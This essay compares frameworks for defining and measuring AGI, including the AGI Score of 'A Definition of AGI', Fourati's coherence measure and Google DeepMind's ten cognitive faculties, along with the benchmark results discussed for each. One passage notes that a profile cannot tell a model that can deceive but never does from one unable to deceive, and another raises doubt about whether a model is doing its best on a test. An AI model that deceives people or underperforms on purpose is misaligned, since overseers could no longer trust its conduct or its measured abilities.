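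Textbooks support a list of abilities better than a workshop's intuitions do, because each ability has research behind it. But the researcher had to accept overlaps in his list, partly because he included topics that separate groups of scientists study under different names. And a textbook on the human mind can show that people have an ability without showing that a machine needs it. He himself asked why an artificial system whose algorithms already reflect our interests should have to care.

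Gruetzemacher and Paradice wanted to redo the roadmap instead. They proposed four half-day sessions, ideally with 15 to 20 experts. One group would work forward from current technologies and another backward from different visions of AGI, and everyone would vote with stickers on what to keep. The sessions would produce a network of possible paths, with one layer for technologies and another for milestones. The network could show where experts agree and where there are gaps between the paths, though a vote can't establish that an AGI needs the most popular items.

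Two later lists rely on research about people. Burnell and colleagues draw on evidence that includes experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that comes mainly from statistical analysis of test scores. Psychologists group abilities in it largely because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, so some data supports the groups, which was never true of the fourteen areas.

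## The ten weighted abilities of "A Definition of AGI", 2025

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility means breadth of skills and proficiency means depth, so a program that wins mathematics competitions but can't follow a film lacks versatility. The list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which one co-author, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped develop.

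Hendrycks and his colleagues thought that people kept changing the criteria for AGI as machines met the old ones. To keep the criteria constant, they turned their definition into ten abilities, each with tests and points. The points add up to an AGI Score between 0 and 100%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. Adams and colleagues had doubted that their own list was either necessary or sufficient. Hendrycks and his colleagues in effect claim that theirs is both, though they qualify this when they discuss its limits.

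"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI by mental abilities, not profits. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered counting an AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

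### How factor analysis works

CHC theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Most of the evidence for it comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains correlations among many test scores by a few underlying factors. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that a person's score on one exactly predicts their score on the other, while a correlation of 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help predict the other.

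Suppose a thousand people take four tests. Two are verbal, and the other two are spatial: in one, people have to recognise a shape after somebody has turned it round, and in the other they have to imagine folding a sheet of paper. Their scores correlate like this:

| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Shape rotation | Paper folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| General knowledge | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
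| Shape rotation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Paper folding | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

The verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other than with the spatial tests. An analyst can explain this with two factors that nobody measured directly, one verbal and one spatial. Suppose each test's correlation with its own factor, called its loading, is 0.8. Two verbal tests that share only the verbal factor will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the two factors have a correlation of 0.5, a verbal test and a spatial test will correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.32. The two factors therefore account for all six correlations.

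Real scores never fit this neatly, so analysts have to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. The method also works only for abilities that vary between people. If everyone who took the tests could recognise their own mother, a test of that ability would produce no correlations and therefore no factor, even though the task takes considerable perceptual skill.

### From 80 narrow abilities to ten

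CHC theory has three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering which name goes with which face. The middle level contains broad abilities, which correspond to the verbal and spatial factors in the example. The top level is a general factor, known as *g*, which accounts for why people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others.

In the example, the verbal and spatial factors correlate at 0.5. Loadings of about 0.71 each on a general factor, *g*, would explain this correlation, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Loadings of 1 and 0.5 would explain it equally well, so analysts need at least three broad abilities to work out how much each depends on *g*. In real data the loadings differ. Reynolds (2025) notes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that reasoning about new problems usually has a high loading on *g* and processing speed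 a lower one.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in McGrew's version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, and skilled movement. They combined two kinds of knowledge into one ability and three kinds of speed into another, and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, which made ten.

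"A Definition of AGI" leaves out touch and movement because it aims to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is a good reason to leave out movement, since a pianist who loses a hand is no less intelligent. It is less convincing for touch, because vision and hearing are senses too and together are worth 20% of the score. The vision tests arguably measure how well a system interprets a picture, not how sharp its camera is, but touch also involves interpretation, as when someone finds the right key in a dark pocket. Voss's "Helen Hawking" design, with its very limited senses, would lose many of the points for vision and hearing.

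The list still includes some movement. In one of the speed tests, the system has to draw circles with a mouse, which can be virtual because "A Definition of AGI" doesn't assume that an AGI has a body.

### The ten abilities and the 2025 scores

Each ability is worth 10%. Reasoning tests are good predictors of how people do on other tests, but the authors didn't know whether this is true of AI systems, so they didn't give reasoning more weight. The table gives an example test for each ability and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

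| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the length of the battery warranty in a manual | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve algebra problems from school competitions | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
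| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a short story two days after reading it | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say what is missing from a picture of an aeroplane | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech recorded in a noisy pub | 0% | 6% |
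| Speed | Say which of two numbers is larger, as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. "A Definition of AGI" tested a version of GPT-4 that could not process images or sound, so GPT-4 also lost points in working memory and speed, where some tests use pictures or sound.

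Both models got zero for long-term memory storage. In retrieval, they got four of the six points for producing ideas and words quickly, but none of the four for avoiding made-up facts. To earn those four, a system must answer SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without looking anything up, and give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition.

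A model that thinks for longer to reason better may lose points for speed under this scheme, because the speed tests include the time it spends thinking about simple questions.

### Ten points for remembering

Hendrycks and colleagues divide long-term memory storage into three kinds of memory and nine tests:

| Kind of memory | Test | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | Link faces, voices and pictures with names | 2 |
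| Associative | Keep to a user's preferences without a reminder | 1 |
| Associative | Carry out a procedure when given only its name | 1 |
| Meaningful | Recall the gist of a story | 1 |
| Meaningful | Recall the gist of a film | 1 |
| Meaningful | Recall what happened, when and with whom | 1 |
| Verbatim | Repeat a phone number or a limerick exactly | 1 |
| Verbatim | Name the items in a set, in any order | 1 |
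| Verbatim | Redraw a diagram or layout | 1 |

In the test of preferences, a user might tell the system to sign work emails "Best" and emails to a partner "Love", then ask for one of each after a week's worth of other conversations. In another example, a user mentions going from 155 to 160 pounds and a week later asks for their body mass index, which the system has to calculate from the new weight.

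In the set test, the system sees 10 to 20 words. After 48 hours' worth of other experience, it must name at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it names must be right. A system that correctly names 18 of 20 words passes if it also gives one wrong word, because 18 of its 19 answers are right, but fails if it gives three, because 18 out of 21 is 86%.

Every test takes place in a new session, so the system can't reread the earlier conversation, and the tester turns off external tools such as internet search. This seems fair, but it doesn't settle how to score agents that keep notes between sessions. An agent with a good filing method could earn several of these points if its notes count as part of the system, but none if they count as an external tool.

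"A Definition of AGI" seems to favour the stricter reading, since it argues that looking things up in a database doesn't replace an integrated memory, and it suggests a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. On that reading, the apparent competency is partly an architecture requirement, as with Voss's demand for lasting learning.

### Reasoning, and what 100% requires

On-the-spot reasoning has five parts. Deduction is worth two points, which a system earns by solving 86% of a set of logic problems correctly, about the human level. Theory of mind is also worth two points. In one example, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The system has to say whether she is likely to know this. Planning a trip that fits a list of conditions is worth one point.

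Adaptation, also worth one point, is measured with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which. After each card the player learns only whether the choice was right, and the rule changes without warning. A system gets the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors.

The remaining four points are for induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern. "A Definition of AGI" uses two private sets of puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which one shape is missing from a grid. The system gets the puzzles once as pictures and once in words. In each form, a system that does better than half of people gets one point, and one that reaches the 90th percentile gets two.

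GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, two of the four points for induction and none for adaptation. Khoja and Hiscott think it struggled with induction mainly because it had trouble seeing the puzzles. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a test of this kind when they were given a description instead of the picture. In a similar set of puzzles, enlarging the grids made models do much worse, although a person would hardly notice the change.

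The threshold for induction also makes a score of 100% demanding. Nine people in ten fall below the 90th percentile, so most would not get full marks. Well-educated people do better than average on such puzzles, but many of them would fall short too. Few adults could produce a realistic video of a bear catching a fish, an example from the visual processing tests. "A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. An AI could therefore match most well-educated adults, and so seem to meet the definition as worded, yet have an AGI Score well below 100%.

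### Strengths that hide weaknesses

An AI system can often use its strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and think it can make the system look more general than it is.

The paper's main example is the use of a long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, in place of long-term memory. A model without long-term memory can process the full record of last week's work again. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when the record gets too long. If an assistant takes in 50,000 words every working day, a window of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, is full after three days. A window five times as large is full after three weeks, when a human assistant is only beginning to be useful.

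The other example is using search in place of recall. A model that invents facts gives better answers when it can look them up. "A Definition of AGI" says this hides two problems: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no growing memory of its own experiences.

People also rely on external records. A doctor looks up doses and a lawyer keeps files, and neither seems less intelligent for it. But doctors remember their patients well enough to know which file to open without rereading all of them every day. A system's use of records in place of memory is a problem when it fails at something memory would have handled. Tests that last for weeks can find such failures, even if the system is allowed to keep notes.

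"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, and for the same reason it warns against relying on its own total score. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which would make it like a person with amnesia. The paper recommends reporting a system's score on each ability as well as the total.

### A list of tasks for people to judge

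*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples that anyone can try on a system and score. It is not a dataset or an automatic test. When it names an existing dataset, it usually treats a good score as necessary but not enough. For example, the image recognition task requires a system to score above 85% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but a system could do so and still fail to recognise objects elsewhere.

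Companies can train a model on questions very similar to those in a fixed test, which makes its score a poor measure of the ability. A tester working from a description of the task can rephrase the questions or write new ones, and can use better tests when they appear.

Two testers may score the same system differently. One music test depends on which part of a piece sounds out of place, and a voice test depends on whether speech sounds natural. "A Definition of AGI" accepts this drawback and expects people to publish their own estimates, which others can then judge. The induction scores are harder to check because the puzzle sets are private.

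"A Definition of AGI" also acknowledges that its examples are in English and that the ones about culture lean towards the United States. Many of the knowledge tests are American school exams. A well-educated adult from Nairobi might know a great deal and still do badly on questions about US popular culture.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies an advantage of starting from CHC theory. Psychologists settled its structure in advance, so nobody can drop an ability after seeing that a favourite system lacks it. But the paper also finds the definition unclear about whether a system only has to do each task when asked, or must also notice what needs doing, as people do. The tests mostly don't require a system to notice this unprompted.

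### Fourati's coherence-based measure

Because the AGI Score is a sum, a high mark in mathematics makes up for a low one in memory. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that general intelligence requires every essential ability to be reasonably good. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise uneven scores by different amounts.

Suppose a system has only two abilities and scores 90 on one and 10 on the other. The ordinary average is 50. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the square root, is 30. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, is 18. For a system that scored 50 on both abilities, all three means would be 50.

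All three means come from one formula with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For any *p* other than 0, the formula raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. A *p* of 1 gives the ordinary average and a *p* of −1 gives the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is used at 0, where 1/*p* is undefined. Fourati's measure averages the formula's results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

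Fourati applied this to the ten scores, using a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16% and its harmonic mean was practically zero. Its coherence-based score was 24%, and GPT-4's was 7%.

He is surely right that an average can hide a disabling weakness, as Hendrycks and colleagues had warned. But his numbers depend heavily on the zero for memory storage. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces every zero with one millionth. With 1% instead, the formula would give GPT-5 a coherence-based score of about 36%.

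A very small improvement has an even larger effect. Suppose GPT-5 could repeat a phone number after two days, and earned one of the ten points for storage. Its AGI Score would go up by one point, but its coherence-based score would rise from 24% to nearly 50%. Two more points for storage would then add only about six percentage points. It is hard to believe that remembering a phone number matters so much more to general intelligence than remembering stories and faces.

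Fourati also recalculated the scores within each ability. GPT-5's hearing score fell from 60% to about 1% because it got zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart, even though it got full marks for transcribing speech. The drop is odd because many people with no sense of rhythm can follow a conversation perfectly well.

Fourati also cites as support the scores of GPT-5 versions on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. They scored between 10% and 18%, which is closer to GPT-5's coherence-based score of 24% than to 58%. This looks like a coincidence. GPT-5's coherence-based score is low mostly because it can't store memories, and the puzzles don't require storing anything from one day to the next. A model that solved all of them but forgot everything overnight would still have a low coherence-based score.

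Fourati doesn't think any single number can capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the ordinary average alongside his measure.

### Does an ability last?

Reynolds, a linguist at Humber Polytechnic in Toronto, objects that under equal weights a slow system counts as just as impaired as one that can't remember, although the slow system can still learn. Yet his own illustrative weights would give memory storage only 7%, less than the 10% it gets when all ten abilities are weighted equally.

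Reynolds's other concern is that a test on one day can't show whether an ability will last. He imagines a model that scores 70% on a reasoning test, then 30% on similar problems a day later. This could happen if the model learned the method from examples in the first session and no longer had them in the second. Otherwise it is unlikely, because a model with fixed weights doesn't get worse at reasoning from one day to the next. The storage tests already include a delay of two days or a week, so they cover part of his concern.

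Reynolds compares intelligence to a biological species. The members of a species share many features, and mechanisms such as common ancestry keep those features together. He thinks general intelligence likewise consists of a set of abilities and whatever keeps them working together under stress. He proposes to measure whether a system keeps what it has learned, corrects its own mistakes over repeated attempts, and has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when conditions change.

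Reynolds measures the stability of this pattern by calculating the correlation between a system's ten scores before and after the change, and converting it to a scale from 0 to 1. But a correlation does not reflect the overall level of the scores. If noise or delay cut all ten in half, the system would still count as perfectly stable. His measure would have to be read together with the scores themselves.

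*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cautions that evaluators need evidence from AI systems before they treat such scores as measures of underlying capacities or use them to make predictions.

### What has changed since GPT-5

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that tracks the industry's progress towards AGI under this definition. But in August 2026 the official website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores from the original paper. The 57% score therefore describes a model from August 2025, and several of the weaknesses behind it have since become smaller.

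The clearest change is in adaptation, for which GPT-5 scored zero. *A Definition of AGI* relates its card-sorting test to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, AGI Society reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up. This is a very large improvement, but adaptation is worth only one point out of a hundred.

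Vision has improved more unevenly. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. But the best models were barely better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that models able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad couldn't reliably read a clock. Reading clocks is one of the tests for visual reasoning, and a system needs to score more than 80% on it.

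Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close all the gaps except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. A system could score above 95% while missing nearly half the points for memory storage. *Continual Learning*, another response to the definition, concluded instead that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive, because the zero score for memory storage shows no measurable progress so far.

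How much of that gap remains depends on what counts as memory. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd judged that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it worked inside software that manages its files and tools, though he didn't measure this. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that it had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither named a definition. To test Astra's memory under *A Definition of AGI*, a tester would have to give it a story, a limerick and a few faces, then two days' worth of other work, and decide whether it may use its notes to recall them.

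## Google DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties, 2026

In March 2026, five months after "A Definition of AGI", thirteen researchers at Google DeepMind published another list of ten, this time of cognitive faculties. Burnell and colleagues thought that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including that paper, didn't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Their list comes with a procedure for comparing AI systems with people, but it doesn't assign points to each faculty or add them into a total score.

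### Eight basic faculties and two composite ones

| Faculty | What it is | Some of the abilities it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting sensory information | Judging distance, understanding speech |
| Generation | Producing outputs | Writing, speaking, moving, using a mouse |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning by watching, by practice, from rewards |
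| Memory | Keeping information over time | Recalling facts and events, remembering to do something later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, analogy, finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely one is to be right, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Directing thought and action towards goals | Planning, resisting habits, working memory |
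| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in particular domains | Mathematics, everyday physics, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Reading expressions, cooperating, negotiating |

Burnell and colleagues regard the first eight faculties as building blocks. They added the two composites because a system may have all eight and still combine them badly. To calm an angry customer, for example, a system has to hear the tone of voice, remember the earlier complaint, work out what the customer wants and hold back a correct but tactless reply. Separate tests of these abilities wouldn't show whether the system can use them all at once.

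Because the two composite faculties draw on the other eight, one fault can show up twice. A system that can't plan will do badly on both executive functions and problem solving, so the number of weak faculties is a poor measure of how many separate faults a system has.

The framework also separates learning from memory. A system told that a shop has moved fails at learning if it never takes in the new address, and at memory if it gives the new address on Monday but the old one on Friday. Memory also includes forgetting, because a system that never discards outdated facts will store and retrieve information less efficiently.

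### What a system does, not how

The list concerns what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues didn't want to prescribe how to build one, and they expected machines to work differently from brains. For instance, psychologists usually divide human memory into short-term and long-term memory, but a machine may not share these brain mechanisms. The taxonomy instead covers how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. An agent that keeps notes as a built-in feature and answers correctly a week later would therefore seem to count as remembering, whereas "A Definition of AGI" leans towards giving it no credit.

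Two entries, reasoning and the generation of internal thoughts, fit this principle poorly. Burnell and colleagues say that automatic pattern matching wouldn't normally count as reasoning. But if two systems always reach the same correct conclusions, a tester can disqualify one only by looking at how it reached them. Burnell and colleagues also admit that the generation of internal thoughts may be impossible to evaluate. A system that solved every problem without such thoughts should lose nothing on a list of accomplishments.

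### From tasks to a cognitive profile

In the first of the protocol's three stages, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private and ask an independent third party to audit the tasks and results. They vary the format because a quirk of multiple-choice questions, for example, can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the faculty. They also try to isolate one faculty at a time, which is difficult when poor vision can look like poor reasoning, as with GPT-5's visual puzzles.

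Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They chose adults with this much schooling because real situations require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and through education.

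Finally, testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. These ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

Suppose an AI office assistant outperforms 99% of adults at reasoning, 30% at learning and 70% in each of the other eight faculties. Burnell and colleagues would say that it has significant cognitive weaknesses and is likely to struggle in some real situations, because it is below the human median in learning. It might spot a flaw in a contract that almost everyone else would miss, then need several explanations of a new filing procedure. Its average percentile, about 69, hides this weakness, but developers can see from the profile of separate scores that they need to improve its learning.

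They would also ask how certain the figure of 30 is. The tasks may be too few or badly worded, or may measure something other than learning. A model can also score very differently when it repeats the same task. If the assistant scored at the 15th percentile on one run and the 55th on the next, nobody could say whether it learns worse than a typical adult.

Google DeepMind has since built a benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, around this last problem. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced it in November with 544 prompts. It checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model that is right 99% of the time on each of ten such questions will get all ten right only about 90% of the time.

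### What the profile leaves undecided

A profile reports each faculty separately, so it doesn't require a rule for how far strength in reasoning makes up for weakness in learning. "A Definition of AGI" needs such a rule because it combines abilities into one score, and it makes every ability worth ten points. But anyone using a profile to decide whether the office assistant is an AGI must still choose how high each percentile has to be. Burnell and colleagues describe one system that is above the median in all ten faculties and another at the 99th percentile in all ten, but they call neither an AGI. Even for the second, they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

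Testers also still have to combine scores within each faculty. If they average the scores for six kinds of learning, a system with full marks in five and zero in learning by watching gets 83%. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory, which estimates ability from which tasks a system passes and how hard each one is, might give better results, but someone would still have to choose how many tasks of each kind to include.

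Most people would fail a standard that required them to score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would meet it. The other ten would have "significant cognitive weaknesses" by the standard that Burnell and colleagues apply to machines, although most of them presumably have jobs and run households.

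For the same reason, a system just above the median in every faculty beats half the sample at reasoning and a partly different half at learning. Under the same assumptions, it beats only about one person in 11 in all ten faculties, so it doesn't match half the sample in any ordinary sense. This matters much less at the 99th percentile, where at most one person in ten could beat the system in even one faculty.

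Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. Nearly all adults can name the objects in ordinary photographs. If 990 of the 1,000 people named at least 98 of 100 objects correctly and a system named 97, the system would be at about the 1st percentile, although few users would notice a problem.

### Does a weak faculty matter at work?

Burnell and colleagues make a fairly limited claim, that a significant weakness in any faculty will leave a system unable to do some ordinary human tasks. They don't say which tasks or how many, and they don't claim that a system without such a weakness can do everything people do.

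Google DeepMind argues on theoretical grounds that a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long jobs with many steps, and that one with little social understanding would probably handle complicated dealings with people badly. It says that researchers still have to demonstrate these links and find out how much each faculty matters in practice.

To test whether poor learning limits an AI assistant at work, one could give the same job for a month to two assistants whose cognitive profiles differ mainly in learning, and see which tasks only the better learner could do. If the weaker learner did everything that ordinary employees do, its poor learning would not have been a handicap, at least in that job. Burnell and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a system also test it on the actual work. The cognitive tests can then help explain any failures.

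A profile also omits what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. This is awkward for deception, which Burnell and colleagues include among the taxonomy's social skills while noting that it could be harmful. A system that could deceive people but never did would deserve full marks, but a tester who saw only honest answers couldn't distinguish it from a system unable to deceive.

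### Text, LiDAR, smell, creativity and speed

People have to see, hear or feel language, but a language model receives text directly as a series of tokens. Burnell and colleagues treat this as a separate form of perception, and an imperfect one, since models have had trouble with spelling. It is easier than reading in one respect, because the model doesn't have to pick out letters on a page. They therefore say that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

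Google DeepMind leaves touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of its detailed list for now. It is unclear how much they matter for intelligent behaviour, and a system may not need every sense, though all three would help a cooking robot. The list does include movement, under generation, so a robot gets credit for turning a key in a lock but not for finding the right key by touch.

Machines also have some abilities that people lack. Some can measure distances with LiDAR, which times reflected laser light, and some models can generate images directly. Percentiles can't be used to rate these abilities, because there are no human scores to compare with. Burnell and colleagues leave such abilities to later versions of the taxonomy.

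The taxonomy has no separate entry for creativity. A creative product is commonly thought to be both new and good, but people disagree about what is good, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. The taxonomy instead covers abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking, knowing a lot about the world and solving problems.

Speed isn't a faculty either, although it counts for 10% of the AGI Score. A system's speed depends partly on how it thinks and partly on its chips and network connection. Burnell and colleagues want testers to record response times for all the faculties, because a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

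### Testing the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a test of the model alone wouldn't predict how the product performs. But if a system looks up historical events on the web during a memory test, even perfect answers only show that it can search. Burnell and colleagues also admit the odd consequence that the same model seems to become more intelligent when engineers put better software around it.

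Burnell and colleagues' partial solution is to give the people in the sample the same tools. If everyone can search the web, the comparison is fair, but it now compares how well they search. A test of memory still has to restrict the tools, and Burnell and colleagues say that testers must decide which tools to allow for each test separately.

The choice can greatly change the result. *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026), written by two employees of Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, describes a dispute over one of Kaggle's benchmarks. An AI company objected to its model's score, reran the test and published a much better one. The company had turned on "compaction", which shortens the record of earlier work so that the model can continue, while Kaggle had left it off for every model. Both scores may have been accurate measurements of different systems.

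### The Kaggle hackathon

Burnell and colleagues had found few good tests for several of the faculties. Along with the taxonomy, they announced a Kaggle hackathon, open from 17 March to 16 April, to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the best two entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the best four overall.

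The results came out on 1 June, according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. One of the four grand prizes went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, which measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece also reports that users of the forum Hacker News accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work. This is only an accusation, and a benchmark could be sound even if an AI wrote it. Judging the entries was evidently difficult. Nicholas Kang of Kaggle had said during the contest that judging innovation and creativity requires human experts, and that getting them to agree takes work.

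Turn Bench, a set of simple games, won one of the prizes for executive functions. One of its two designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to change strategy. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, added "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

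In the battle games, the player has three creatures and must find out which ones do well against which opponents. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept checking its other creatures until about the thirteenth, when the rules reversed. It didn't explore again after that. All five people who tried these games found them trivial.

Five testers are enough to show that the games aren't hard for everybody, but too few to show how a model compares with the range of human performance. The designer also doubts that one prompt can show whether a model is doing its best, and admits that nothing yet links Turn Bench scores to performance in real work.

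Another entry for executive functions tests how well models plan staff shifts. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) reports that the average score across all models fell from 81.5 out of 100 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones, which can have up to 3,360 slots to fill. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8. Planning got harder for the models as the problems grew, but this doesn't show that they plan worse than people, since few adults could fill 3,360 slots well by hand.

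Access to tools could also affect scores on the shift-planning test, which uses an optimisation program to find the best possible answer to each problem. A system that could run such a program itself might score close to 100, and the test would then measure how well it could describe the problem to the program.

Metacognition is harder to test, because a model's statement that it is 80% sure may have little to do with how it acts. The co-designer of Turn Bench suggests making models bet. Suppose a model gains one dollar for a right answer, loses four for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer. To make the most money on average, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%, so its choices reveal how confident it is.

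*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry for metacognition, gave seven models 100 items each, three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.53. To use the 0.58 in a cognitive profile, a tester would need to know what share of adults score lower on the same items and whether the items measure metacognition. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) describes its five tests, which compare models' confidence with their accuracy, as probes of calibration, not as a validated scale of metacognition.

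The hackathon is also hard to reconcile with the protocol's requirement for private tests. Kang and Aaron explain that Kaggle wants its hackathon results to be open source so that others can build on them, but developers can then train their models on the published questions. The shift-planning test partly avoids this problem because a program generates its questions and can produce new ones.

The ten faculties can be used without a human sample. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller that developers can add to a language-model agent to regulate its behaviour without giving it new capabilities. The paper uses the faculties to specify where in the agent the controller acts, and examines what changes when the controller is added. Because this doesn't require comparing the agent with people, the taxonomy only has to provide a clear vocabulary.

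## Whether a list can be complete

Each of the six lists leaves out something that another includes. The table compares them on nine items researchers have argued about. It uses the version of Newell's list in Anderson and Lebiere's *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* (2003) and the twelve requirements Voss gave in 2023.

| Item | Newell (2003 version) | Voss (2023) | Laird and Wray (2010) | Roadmap workshop (2012) | AGI Score (2025) | Google DeepMind (2026) |
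|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | No | Actions, possibly virtual | No | Yes | Mouse pointer only | Yes |
| Emotion and motivation | No | No | No | Yes | No | Setting goals, expressing emotion |
| Social understanding | No | Theory of mind | No | Yes | Spread over three abilities | Yes |
| Language | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Creativity | No | New concepts | No | Yes | Producing ideas and images | Only abilities that contribute to it |
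| Speed | Yes | Learning in real time | Quick decisions | No | Yes | Measured, but not a faculty |
| Metacognition | Self-awareness | Yes | Yes | Self-awareness, self-control | No | Yes |
| Lasting learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consciousness | Yes | No | No | Self-awareness | No | No |

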